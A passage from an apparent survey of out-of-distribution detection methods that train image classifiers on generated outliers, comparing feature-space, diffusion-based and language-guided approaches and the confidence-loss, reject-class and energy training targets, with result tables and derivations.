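The most useful independent evidence for the method by Sensoy and colleagues comes from a rival team, Oberdiek and colleagues. In the earlier table of their results, the method is listed as GEN and scored higher than ordinary training on all three collections of colour photographs. Many of the test images were clearly unlike the training data, so the advantage on near-OOD photographs may be smaller.

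These results suggest that VAE outliers can help with small colour photographs, even though VAEs reproduce photographs less faithfully than digits. The evidence for the type I and type II procedures is weaker. Zheng, Wang and colleagues report that ATOL beat Vernekar and colleagues' method on average FPR95 by 12.0 points on CIFAR-10, 18.3 on CIFAR-100 and 20.7 on ImageNet. But they describe the earlier method as GAN-based, so they may not have tested the VAE version. Vernekar and colleagues did call the choice between a conditional VAE and a conditional GAN arbitrary, although a basic GAN has no encoder to supply the codes that both procedures need.

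Later researchers have kept parts of these methods but replaced the decoder with a diffusion model. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2024) mixes class labels much as CMG does. For a classifier of cats and dogs, it uses the label (1, 1), which marks both classes as fully present. *BOOD* (2025) works similarly to the type II procedure. It selects the training examples whose features lie closest to the border between classes, pushes those features across it, and uses the diffusion model to turn the results into images. BOOD takes the border from a classifier's decisions, whereas Vernekar and colleagues located theirs by the density of the codes.

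A conditional VAE can also detect unfamiliar inputs without generating any outliers. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) does this in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns to act by trial and error. The VAE tends to reconstruct an observation accurately only if its training data included many similar ones with the same label, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unfamiliar. This method doesn't require deciding where to place outliers, but the VAE has to keep running after deployment, whereas a classifier trained on generated outliers works without it.

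## Generating outliers in feature space, with diffusion models and with language models

GANs and VAEs must generate a complete image for every outlier, and neither generates detailed photographs well. Some later methods avoid this problem by generating only the feature vectors that the classifier would compute internally, which have far fewer dimensions than an image. Others replace the GAN or VAE with a diffusion model, usually guided by text, that was trained on a huge number of web images.

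### Outliers as feature vectors

A classifier's last hidden layer summarises each image as a vector of features, and the output layer computes the logits from that vector alone. A developer can therefore train the output layer on an outlier feature vector without generating an image. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, while its feature vector may have only 128.

Xuefeng Du and three co-authors introduced virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) in 2022. It runs alongside ordinary training and repeats these steps:

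1. Pass a batch of training images through the network, and add their feature vectors to a rolling store for each class.
2. Fit a Gaussian to each class's stored vectors by computing their mean and covariance.
3. Draw new vectors from the low-probability tail of each Gaussian. These are the virtual outliers.
4. Train the classifier to give the outliers a higher energy than real feature vectors, alongside its usual classification loss.

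The procedure resembles the one Vernekar and colleagues used to make type II outliers, which also came from the edge of a Gaussian fitted to each class. VOS needs no decoder, so it can easily make new outliers as the features change during training.

In a Gaussian with 128 coordinates, a typical vector has a Mahalanobis distance of about 11.3 from the mean, and the outermost 1% of vectors begin at about 13.0. Outliers drawn from this 1% tail are only about 15% further from the mean than an average training example, so they are plausible boundary samples if the Gaussian fits.

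A virtual outlier has no image, so training on it can change only the layers that come after the features. If the earlier layers map a photograph of an unfamiliar animal to the middle of the "dog" features, training on virtual outliers cannot separate that photograph from photographs of dogs.

Like the type II procedure, VOS places no outliers in the gap when a class has two distinct forms, such as sevens with and without a crossbar. Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS), which Leitian Tao and colleagues published in 2023, drops the Gaussian and finds the edge of the data by looking for isolated examples:

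1. Scale every training feature vector to length 1.
2. Measure the distance from each vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors.
3. Take the vectors with the largest distances as boundary points, since few other examples lie around them.
4. Add random Gaussian noise to each boundary point several times, and keep the result that is furthest from its own $k$-th neighbour.

A seven on the inner edge of one form has fewer neighbours than one in the middle, so it can become a boundary point. Adding noise to it can then produce an outlier in the gap.

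*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests both methods on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-34 throughout. The table gives the average percentage of OOD images missed when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images, followed by accuracy on the known classes.

| Outliers in training | Missed, CIFAR-100 | Missed, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet-100 |
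|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, scored by MSP | 80.15 | 48.08 | 79.04 | 87.64 |
| GAN images | 87.36 | 85.42 | 70.12 | 79.52 |
| VOS | 73.98 | 49.02 | 78.56 | 87.50 |
| NPOS | 46.68 | 44.00 | 78.23 | 85.37 |

The GAN outliers made results worse on both datasets. VOS helped a little on CIFAR-100 and not at all on ImageNet-100. NPOS looks better on both, but its ImageNet-100 average depends on one test set. NPOS missed 9% of surface textures, compared with 66% for MSP, but did worse than MSP on the other three sets, which contain wildlife and scenes.

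A separate team, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), got a similar ranking on CIFAR-100 with a smaller network in *FodFoM*, with average miss rates of 73.6% for MSP, 75.4% for VOS and 52.5% for NPOS. Dropping the Gaussian assumption therefore seems to matter more than moving from pixels to features, at least on CIFAR-100.

### Choosing the direction as well as the distance

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, keep the idea of a centre for each class but choose the direction of each outlier deliberately. Features vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A step along a direction in which real examples hardly vary soon produces a vector unlike any of them, even close to the class centre. Their method, GCOS, uses this as follows:

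1. Apply principal component analysis to a class's features. This finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the features vary along each.
2. Set aside the leading directions that together account for, say, 90% of the variance. The remaining directions are candidates for outliers.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distances of a separate calibration set, and note the values that 95% and 99% of them fall below.
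4. Start at the class mean and move along one candidate direction, or along the average of several. Find the two step lengths at which the distance reaches the 95% and 99% values.
5. Pick a random length between the two and a random sign. The resulting vector is the outlier.

Suppose a class has two-dimensional Gaussian feature vectors, with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second. Then 95% of the vectors have a Mahalanobis distance below 2.45, and 99% below 3.03. GCOS would place its outliers between 0.49 and 0.61 units from the mean along the second axis. VOS would sample from a tail that surrounds the class and extends about 9 units from the mean along the first axis.

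With 128 Gaussian features, the 95% distance is about 12.5 standard deviations, and an outlier made along a single direction has to be that far out in that direction. An ordinary training example has a similar total distance spread over 128 directions, with about one standard deviation in each. The outlier is no more extreme overall than the most unusual training images, but it is extremely unusual in one direction.

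Karzanov and Detyniecki compared the methods on four tasks. In the dog task, for example, the unfamiliar images show breeds similar to those in the training data. The table gives AUROC as a percentage.

| Outliers in training | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Manufactured items | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60 | 88.35 | 94.86 | 69.74 |
| VOS | 94.71 | 99.25 | 80.37 | 70.52 |
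| GCOS | 99.50 | 99.55 | 95.61 | 79.23 |

GCOS scored better than both VOS and training without outliers in every task, but its gains over VOS on dogs and over no outliers on manufactured items are negligible. VOS lowered the score on manufactured items by 14 points. The FPR95 values for manufactured items are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests that they were computed from only 65 images.

The coloured digits also test something different from the other tasks, because each digit has a fixed colour in training and the "unfamiliar" images show the same digits in swapped colours. Under OpenOOD's label-based rule, a three in a new colour is still in-distribution, so a detector is wrong to flag it.

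GCOS also changes the training loss, so its gains come from the two changes together. It is designed to place outliers around the outside of the classes. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, its outliers lie on the far sides of neighbouring classes, whereas VOS also places some between them.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BootOOD* that near-OOD images tend to fall between classes because they combine features of several known classes, so their method fills that space with generated outliers. It depends on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. In neural collapse, the features of each class bunch tightly around their mean, and the class means end up equally far from the overall centre and equally far from one another.

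To make an outlier, BootOOD takes feature vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ from two different classes and mixes them as $\lambda h_i+(1-\lambda)h_j$, with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the class means lie at distance $m$ from the centre, a mixture of two means among $K$ classes lies at distance

$$m\sqrt{1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\frac{K}{K-1}}$$

With ten classes, an equal mixture of features from two classes is therefore at two-thirds of the usual distance from the centre, and a 90:10 mixture is at 89%. BootOOD trains the network to place such mixtures on shells closer to the centre than real features. It does this through a small extra output layer, which the developer discards after training. VOS and GCOS instead use the class scores to separate outliers from known images.

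However, the published algorithm picks the target shell for each mixture at random, so the extra layer cannot predict the shell from the mixture. It is therefore unclear why several shells should help, although four did better than one in Wang and colleagues' tests.

With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD, BootOOD had an AUROC of 83.1%, compared with 81.6% for an ordinary classifier scored by its largest logit. The best score to use at test time varied by dataset. Vector length, the property BootOOD is meant to shape, gave the best AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 92.4%, but only 43.1% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than chance. Wang and colleagues say they chose the score for each dataset using only in-distribution validation images, but no one can tell from those images alone which score best separates unfamiliar ones.

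### DREAM-OOD: turning unlikely vectors into pictures

A feature vector can't be inspected by eye or used to train the layers that process pixels. In *Dream the Impossible*, Du and colleagues propose DREAM-OOD, which applies the sampling idea from NPOS to a diffusion model to generate outliers as images.

The diffusion model is Stable Diffusion, which generates an image to match a text prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors called embeddings, which guide the removal of noise. A developer can generate images of a known class by typing its name, but outliers are harder to request because there are far too many unfamiliar things to name and the most useful ones lie just beyond the known classes. Du and colleagues therefore look for embeddings that correspond to no word but are near those of the known classes.

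The first step brings photographs and words into a common space. For each class name $y$, Stable Diffusion's text encoder supplies a fixed embedding $\mathcal{T}(y)$. Du and colleagues train an image network to turn each photograph into a vector $z$ of length 1 that points towards the embedding of its class, by minimising

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathcal{T}(y)^{\top}z/t\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\mathcal{T}(y_j)^{\top}z/t\big)}$$

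This is the usual cross-entropy, with the similarity between photograph and class name as the logit. The temperature $t$ is 0.1, so a class whose similarity is 0.4 higher than another's is about 55 times as probable. After training, the photographs of each class form a compact cluster around its name.

The remaining steps generate the outliers and use them:

1. Find photographs at the edge of the clusters by their distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, as in NPOS.
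2. Add Gaussian noise to the vector of each such photograph several times, and keep the most isolated result, $v$.
3. Put $v$ in place of the class name's embedding in a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a [class]", and let Stable Diffusion draw the image.
4. Repeat until there are 1,000 images per class, or 100,000 in all, and train a new classifier to separate them from the real photographs by energy.

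In the same tests as VOS and NPOS above, DREAM-OOD missed 40.3% of OOD images on CIFAR-100 and 38.8% on ImageNet-100, compared with 46.7% and 44.0% for NPOS. Accuracy on the known classes stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary training.

DREAM-OOD's gain on ImageNet-100 is smaller than one of the paper's comparisons suggests. Du and colleagues report an improvement of almost 20 points over NPOS, which they call "the best baseline", on a set of scenes called Places. But in their results, ReAct, which clips unusually large features in an already trained classifier, missed 45.1% of those scenes. DREAM-OOD missed 39.9%, so its lead over the best alternative was about 5 points.

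Du and colleagues also tried simpler ways of steering Stable Diffusion. On ImageNet-100, adding noise to the class names' embeddings gave an AUROC of 89.9%, and blending the embeddings of two classes gave 90.8%, compared with 92.0% for DREAM-OOD. The blends often still produced images of a known class. Prompting with the names of the 900 other ImageNet classes gave the worst result, 87.8%, which was lower than the 90.0% for MSP with no outliers. Realistic images of other things are evidently not enough if they lie far from the known classes.

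The amount of noise has to be moderate for the same reason. Pictures of jellyfish and ladybirds became steadily less recognisable as the variance rose, and a variance of 0.2 produced far-OOD images that no longer helped the classifier find a tight boundary.

However, even a small variance per coordinate produces a long noise vector, because embeddings in this version of Stable Diffusion have 768 coordinates. If the noise is added as in the published formula, the smallest variance that Du and colleagues tested, 0.02 per coordinate, gives a noise vector about 3.9 units long, while the photograph's vector has length 1. Their sum would point mostly in a random direction, so it is doubtful that the outliers are boundary samples.

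### Finding the edge inside the diffusion model

In *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) found that DREAM-OOD's published outliers for CIFAR-100 bore little resemblance to the classes they came from, and attributed this to a mismatch between the two networks the method uses. DREAM-OOD selects unusual embeddings using its own image network but generates the images with Stable Diffusion, and an embedding at the edge of a class for one network is not necessarily at the edge for the other.

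NCIS uses the diffusion model itself to find an embedding for each training photograph. It adds noise to the photograph, starts from the embedding of its class name, and adjusts the embedding so that Stable Diffusion predicts the noise more accurately. After three adjustments, the embedding represents that particular photograph and not just its class. Repeating this for the whole training set maps out the embeddings from which the model generates images of each class. For CIFAR-100, the mapping took about 13 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

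These embeddings may form curved shapes that a Gaussian describes badly. Suppose a class's embeddings have two coordinates and lie along the curve $b=a^2$, with $a$ spread evenly from −2 to 2. Their mean is (0, 1.33), so a fitted Gaussian has its highest density there, although that point lies inside the curve and no example is near it.

NCIS first straightens the curve. In this example, the map $(a,b)\mapsto(a,\,b-a^2)$ sends every point on the curve to a second coordinate of 0, so a Gaussian fits much better. A point such as (1, 0.5) lies off the straightened line. Reversing the map turns it into (1, 1.5), just above the original curve, and Stable Diffusion can generate an image from it. In practice, a neural network learns a reversible map for each class. The network is designed to keep volumes unchanged, because otherwise it could seem to fit well just by squeezing all the embeddings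 together.

NCIS missed 10.8% of OOD images on CIFAR-100, compared with 40.3% for DREAM-OOD, and 33.9% on ImageNet-100, compared with 38.8%. Doorenbos and colleagues then changed one component at a time on CIFAR-100, using 6,400 outliers in each case, and the results change how the large gain on that dataset should be interpreted.

| Resizing of outliers | Sampling | Embeddings | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
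| Nearest neighbour | NPOS | DREAM-OOD | 48.8 |
| Bilinear | NPOS | DREAM-OOD | 33.5 |
| Bilinear | Gaussian, no straightening | DREAM-OOD | 29.5 |
| Bilinear | Gaussian, no straightening | NCIS | 20.2 |
| Bilinear | Straightened | NCIS | 18.6 |
| Both, at random | Straightened | NCIS | 12.8 |

Stable Diffusion generates large images, which must be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to match CIFAR-100. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels and leaves jagged edges, while bilinear resizing averages neighbouring pixels and produces a smoother image. The two changes to resizing account for 21 of the 36 points between the first row and the last. The better embeddings account for 9, and straightening, the idea in the paper's title, accounts for less than 2.

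Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond more to such low-level traces than to what a picture shows. A classifier can apparently learn to recognise outliers by how they were shrunk, and its performance on a test set then depends on how the test images were shrunk. NCIS still beats DREAM-OOD when both use the same resizing method, but comparisons between generators on small images need to keep that method fixed.

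NCIS has some outside support on larger images. In the four tasks that Karzanov and Detyniecki used for GCOS, NCIS had an average AUROC of 92.0%, compared with 85.8% for DREAM-OOD and 93.5% for GCOS. NCIS was the best of the three on manufactured items. On dog breeds, DREAM-OOD scored 79.0%, while the same detector without outliers scored 88.4%. GCOS achieved its slightly higher average without generating any images, but its developers ran the comparison and adapted the diffusion methods to each dataset.

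BOOD, the 2025 method that pushes features across the border between two classes, locates the edge of a class differently from NPOS and DREAM-OOD. Those methods select isolated examples, which may be odd pictures that the classifier still labels easily, while BOOD selects examples whose label would change with a small shift in their features. It is well suited to confusions between known classes, but a decision border gives little information about the outer side of a class, where there is no neighbouring class to confuse it with.

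### Letting words suggest the outliers

DREAM-OOD and NCIS describe each class to the diffusion model with a single name. FodFoM, by Chen and colleagues, gives the diffusion model more information by combining several pretrained models. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes every training photograph. Because BLIP-2 often writes only "bird" where the class is "little blue heron", Chen and colleagues put the class name in front of each caption. CLIP's text encoder then turns each description into an embedding $t_i$.

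For each class, FodFoM selects the 20% or 30% of descriptions least like the class average $\mu$ and pushes them slightly further out:

$$t_i^{\text{out}}=t_i+\gamma\,\frac{t_i-\mu}{\lVert t_i-\mu\rVert}$$

Stable Diffusion draws the outliers from the shifted embeddings. The steps are very small, since $\gamma$ is at most 0.00015 for the CIFAR datasets. If the CLIP embeddings are scaled to length 1, as is usual, the shift changes them by at most 0.015%. Stable Diffusion should then draw almost the same picture as it would from the original description, which names the known class. Many of the intended outliers may therefore be unusual but valid herons, the problem that Zheng, Wang and colleagues call mistaken OOD generation.

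FodFoM also makes a second kind of outlier, which needs no generator. It uses GroundingDINO, a model that finds named objects in pictures, to locate the known object in a training photograph, then blurs the object so that only the background is recognisable. This teaches the classifier that a stretch of water is not evidence of a speedboat. FodFoM makes these outliers only from photographs in which the object fills less than half of the frame. The classifier learns to put both kinds of outlier into a reject class.

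Chen and colleagues measured how much each kind contributes. All the rows below use the same detection score, and the figures are average percentages of OOD images missed.

| Outliers in training | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.06 | 44.06 |
| Blurred objects | 53.32 | 35.49 |
| Stable Diffusion images | 40.85 | 36.32 |
| Both | 35.31 | 35.00 |
| Both, with an added contrastive loss | 33.17 | 33.44 |

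The generated images made the larger difference on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, blurring the objects worked slightly better than using images made with BLIP-2, CLIP and Stable Diffusion, and adding the generated images to the blurred photographs gained only half a point.

FodFoM's lead over NPOS also depends on the classifier. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, FodFoM missed 33.2% of OOD images and NPOS missed 52.5%. With the deeper ResNet-34, FodFoM missed 44.6% and NPOS missed 45.8%.

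RODEO, the method of Mirzaei and colleagues, chooses its outliers by meaning. It starts with a label, such as "screw", and works in four steps:

1. Find related words with Word2Vec, a model that places words with similar uses close together. For "screw", one result is "nail". Remove any that CLIP rates as too close to the original label, and add phrases for damaged versions, such as "broken screw".
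2. Take a real training image and add noise to it. The amount is random, between 30% and 60% of the way to pure noise.
3. Remove the noise with a diffusion model. At each step, nudge the image towards the new label, using CLIP's measure of how well a picture and a text match.
4. Discard the result if it still matches the original label too well.

Each outlier begins as a real training image, so it keeps much of the data's framing and style. Because the amount of noise varies, some outliers are close to the original and others are quite different. The last step addresses the mistake that FodFoM's small shifts can cause. Its threshold is the average CLIP match between ImageNet photographs and incorrect labels, so it may be less reliable for X-rays or close-ups of metal parts.

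Mirzaei and colleagues replaced RODEO's outliers with DREAM-OOD's in their detector, which also trains on adversarially altered images. Across six image datasets, the average AUROC on unaltered images fell from 85.1% to 62.4%. The drop was largest on chest X-rays, from 79.6% to 44.1%. They suggest that DREAM-OOD defaults to the styles Stable Diffusion learned from the web because it generates each image from an embedding alone, rather than starting from a real X-ray.

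Phrases for damage helped RODEO less than one might hope. On photographs of manufactured items, where the unfamiliar images show such damage, it scored 61.5%, only a little better than DREAM-OOD's 55.0%.

A 2026 study of street scenes used a language model to propose objects to paint into the images as outliers. This suits driving, where the danger is often one strange object in an otherwise ordinary street, and the rest of the image should remain in-distribution. A quarter of the outliers gave most of the benefit, so a developer may be able to generate far fewer than the full method does. However, 20 of the 90 classes of outlier also occurred in the test sets, so the detector had trained on some kinds of object that were supposed to be unfamiliar. Such overlap is likely unless someone checks for it, because a language model asked for things that might turn up on a road will naturally propose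 things that the makers of a road test also thought of.

### The outside data in a pretrained generator

Du and colleagues describe DREAM-OOD as needing only the in-distribution data and the class names, and Doorenbos and colleagues say the same of all the methods in their comparison. Both descriptions omit what Stable Diffusion had already learned from its training set of 5 billion pairs of images and captions from the web. That set is about 60 times the size of 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that Hendrycks and colleagues drew on for outlier exposure. Generating outliers with a model trained on web-scale images therefore uses outside data indirectly, even if the developer never handles those images.

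VOS, NPOS, GCOS and BootOOD don't have this source, because they build their outliers from the features of the classifier's own training images. When DREAM-OOD beats NPOS, NPOS has used images from only a hundred classes, while DREAM-OOD can draw on pictures of almost everything, probably including the bedrooms, textures and wildlife in the test sets. Using this extra knowledge may be legitimate in practice, but it means that the gain can't be credited to the sampling procedure alone.

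If privacy rules or licences prevent a developer from using web photographs as outliers, they may rule out a generator trained on such photographs too. Generated outliers are also harder to filter than an ordinary dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues could use labels to remove the known classes from their outliers, but a generated image has no independent label, so RODEO has to use another pretrained model to judge whether the image belongs to a known class.

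Outside knowledge is also limited in fields with few images on the web. Doorenbos and colleagues list medical imaging as a limitation of NCIS because Stable Diffusion's fixed image decoder can't produce realistic scans, and they propose using generators trained for the particular field. RODEO, which uses a version of CLIP trained on 67 million examples, relies on less outside data than DREAM-OOD but did much better on head scans and chest X-rays. For these images, starting from a real scan evidently matters more than the size of the generator's training set.

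A detector can also use pretrained knowledge without any generated images. Mirzaei and colleagues tested a detector by Liznerski and colleagues that is built directly on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with text. On unaltered images with one CIFAR-10 class as the known data, it had an AUROC of 99.6%, compared with 87.4% for RODEO. RODEO's adversarial training lowers its score on unaltered images, but the difference is large enough to suggest that, for everyday photographs, using a pretrained model directly can work better than using one to generate outliers for a smaller network. On head scans, RODEO scored higher, at 87.3% compared with 82.4% for the CLIP detector.

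## Training the classifier on generated outliers

After generating outliers, a developer has to decide what the classifier should output for them. The confidence loss trains the classifier to give each of the $K$ known classes the same probability on an outlier. A reject class adds output $K+1$, to which the classifier learns to assign all outliers. Energy training separates outliers from real data by a score computed from the logits. All three targets would lead to nearly the same detector with unlimited examples and a perfectly flexible network, but the detectors can behave very differently in regions without training examples, and the best-performing one varies between experiments.

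### What a perfect classifier would learn

The earlier formula for the ideal prediction under the confidence loss comes from choosing the predicted probabilities $q_k$ separately at each point $x$. Write $p(k\mid x)$ for the true probability of class $k$ and $p_G(x)$ for the density of the generated outliers. Apart from a constant, the loss at that point is

$$-p_{\text{in}}(x)\sum_{k}p(k\mid x)\log q_k-\beta\,p_G(x)\sum_k\frac1K\log q_k=-\sum_k w_k\log q_k$$

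where $w_k=p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k\mid x)+\beta\,p_G(x)/K$. At the minimum, $w_k/q_k$ must be the same for every class. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a class with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio would reduce the loss. Each $q_k$ is therefore proportional to $w_k$, and since the probabilities sum to one,

$$q_k=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k\mid x)+\beta\,p_G(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\beta\,p_G(x)}$$

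With a reject class, the outlier term is $-\beta\,p_G(x)\log q_{K+1}$, and the same reasoning gives

$$q_k=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k\mid x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\beta\,p_G(x)},\qquad q_{K+1}=\frac{\beta\,p_G(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\beta\,p_G(x)}$$

The table shows the results for ten classes, $\beta=1$ and an image whose label is certain.

| Density at the image | Confidence loss: correct class | Reject class: correct class | Reject class: output $K+1$ |
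|---|---|---|---|
| Training data nine times denser | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Equal | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outliers nine times denser | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Dividing the reject probability equally among the ten known classes gives exactly the prediction under the confidence loss, so the two detectors rank images in the same order when labels are certain.

The confidence loss and a reject class can rank ambiguous images differently. Suppose a digit could equally well be a 4 or a 9, and training data are nine times denser than outliers around it. Under the confidence loss, its top probability is 0.46, lower than the 0.55 for a clear digit where the densities are equal. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) therefore ranks the ambiguous digit as less familiar, although it lies in a more familiar region. A perfect reject class avoids this mistake because it gives the ambiguous digit a reject probability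 of 0.10, the same as for a clear digit at the same density ratio.

Adding a reject class has two of the same limits as using the confidence loss. If the outliers perfectly imitate the training data, the classifier learns nothing useful from them, because it then gives every training image a reject probability of 0.5. For inputs unlike both the training data and the outliers, its prediction depends on how the network extrapolates.

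### Separating energies

Softmax probabilities ignore the overall level of the logits, so that level is free to carry other information. The energy measures it:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

If a ten-class classifier gives one class a logit of 5 and the others 0, the energy is −5.06. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy to −15.06 without changing any probability. Training can therefore give real images low energy and outliers high energy without, in principle, affecting the choice among known classes.

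VOS, which draws outlier feature vectors from the tails of fitted Gaussians, trains the classifier this way. Karzanov and Detyniecki write its additional loss as a two-way classification problem. A learned function $\phi$ turns the energy of a feature vector $z$ into a logit, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns that into a probability that $z$ is in-distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{in}}\big[-\log\sigma(\phi(E(z)))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{out}}\big[-\log\big(1-\sigma(\phi(E(z)))\big)\big]$$

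At best, $\phi(E(z))$ equals the logarithm of the data density divided by the outlier density, which is the same ratio that a reject class learns. In one special case the two methods are identical. If the reject class has a fixed logit of 0, its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-E(x)}}$$

With $\phi(E)=-E$ and equal weights, the sum of the VOS loss and the ordinary cross-entropy equals the loss for this reject class, so energy training can have the same effect as adding a reject class, without the extra output.

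GCOS, Karzanov and Detyniecki's own method, uses a margin instead. For a real vector and an outlier with strangeness scores $S(z_{\text{in}})$ and $S(z_{\text{out}})$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;S(z_{\text{in}})-S(z_{\text{out}})+m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is the difference between the median and the 95th percentile of the real vectors' scores in the current batch. If these are −12 and −9, the margin is 3, and a pair adds nothing to the loss once the outlier scores at least 3 higher than the real vector. Training then concentrates on pairs whose scores are still too close, whereas the VOS loss keeps pushing every pair apart, though the push weakens as their scores separate.

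### Far from the data

In April 2019, Vernekar and colleagues argued that the confidence loss fails far from the data even when the outliers are well placed near it. They start from Hein and colleagues' theorem that a ReLU network's confidence keeps growing along an outward line unless the largest logits have the same slope.

Training on an outlier near the data makes the logits equal at that point, but they can still diverge farther from the data. Suppose a two-class network has equal logits at an outlier 4 units from the data, and the difference between them grows by 0.5 with each unit beyond it. At 24 units from the data, the difference is 10, and the network gives one class a probability of 0.99995.

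The theorem also applies to a network with a reject class, but high confidence is harmless if it is in the reject class. That requires the reject class's logit to have the steepest slope in every outer region. Keeping one slope steeper than the others is easier than keeping them exactly equal, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change which slope is steepest. Similarly, in energy training, the energy eventually rises without limit along any outward line on which every known class's logit falls.

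Vernekar and colleagues tested the argument on their two Gaussian clouds at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They treated every point more than three standard deviations from both centres as OOD, and tested the networks on points spread over a square from −50 to 50 on each axis. The networks had two hidden layers of 500 units.

When the training outliers lay only near the clouds, the network trained with the confidence loss was highly confident about many distant test points, while the network with a reject class assigned the test outliers to that class. When the training outliers came from the whole square, both networks separated the clouds from the outliers well. This required little extrapolation because the training and test outliers covered the same area.

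The confidence loss also failed with different numbers of hidden units and input dimensions. It failed less severely with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. The published evidence consists of plots, with no error rates.

The result conflicts with the earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which training on outliers from a square reaching to 20 made a network uncertain as far out as 50. Both networks had two hidden layers of 500 units, but the placement of the outliers may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues filled the square with outliers, so their network had to keep its logits nearly equal over a range of distances. Vernekar and colleagues placed outliers only near the clouds, which constrains the logits over a much shorter distance.

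They acknowledge that they can't guarantee the reject class will score highest in every outer region. The bounded range of pixel values also limits their argument. To measure how much protection this bound gives, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixels of random noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident, then projected the images back into the valid range. The table gives the percentage of projected images on which the classifier was still more than 95% confident. The last column is for classifiers that Hein and colleagues trained with a confidence penalty on adversarially altered noise.

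| Known data | Ordinary training | Penalty on altered noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| SVHN | 99.9 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |

A classifier can therefore be overconfident even within a bounded range, but a confidence penalty can remove much of that overconfidence. However, the test images and the training outliers both began as noise, so the result may not hold for other unfamiliar images.

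In October 2019, Vernekar and colleagues included a test on inputs outside the valid pixel range. They drew random points from a sphere around the origin, with a radius equal to the length of the longest training image vector. An MNIST classifier with a reject class and VAE outliers missed none of these points at the usual 95% setting, while joint GAN training with the confidence loss missed 21.6%. The two classifiers differed in both their outliers and their training targets, so we can't tell from this test which difference mattered. ODIN, which used a classifier trained without outliers, also missed none.

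### Evidence for the confidence loss

Lee and colleagues had already compared the two targets on images and found that the reject class performed worse. They describe a classifier that recognises house numbers, but the results match their CIFAR-10 classifier, which had SVHN house numbers as its training outliers. The table gives AUROC in per cent. Only the SVHN images resemble the training outliers.

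| OOD test images | Ordinary training | Reject class | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 46.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.6 | 5.2 | 31.8 |
| LSUN | 40.7 | 5.6 | 34.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.2 | 0.1 | 14.1 |

Both targets worked for house numbers but did worse than chance on everything else. The reject class was much worse. With it, the classifier ranked a Tiny ImageNet photograph as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 test image in about 95% of pairs. Lee and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training outliers.

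A reject class can miss unfamiliar inputs that differ from the training outliers, because its score measures how much an input looks like those outliers. Suppose the training outliers are house numbers and the input is a photograph of a bedroom. The photograph gives no evidence for any of ten known classes, so their logits are all 0. It also looks nothing like a house number, so the reject logit is −10. The reject probability is then about 0.000005, and the detector accepts the photograph as familiar. A developer could instead score the network by its highest known-class probability, as an MSP detector does. That probability is only 0.1 here, so the detector would flag the photograph.

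The reject class did badly in this comparison even though the outliers were real house numbers. Vernekar and colleagues' suggested explanation, that Lee and colleagues' generated outliers followed the boundary poorly, therefore can't apply here. Poor coverage is still a plausible cause, as it was for the confidence loss with the same outliers. A reject class might do better with outliers that surround the known classes.

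Poor coverage is less likely to explain the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, who used large and varied collections of real data as outliers. Outlier exposure improved classifiers with a reject class, but they were still "not as competitive" as ordinary classifiers trained with the confidence loss. The paper gives no figures for the reject class, so the gap could be small. For a related design with a separate output for each class, it reports a mean AUROC of 97.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.8% for the ordinary design.

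Vernekar and colleagues accept that their argument gives no reason to prefer either target when the outliers represent the whole OOD region, but they add that a finite sample can't represent an unbounded input space. The case for the reject class is therefore strongest when inputs have no natural limits, as with some sensor readings, and the outliers closely surround the data. Even then, the support comes mostly from a two-dimensional experiment. For images with varied outliers, the direct comparisons favour the confidence loss.

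Hein and colleagues also remark that a "reject option" would not help against distant inputs. They cite work on classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. Such a classifier would still answer when it is wrongly confident, so the remark isn't evidence against a reject class.

### Setting the weight and the score

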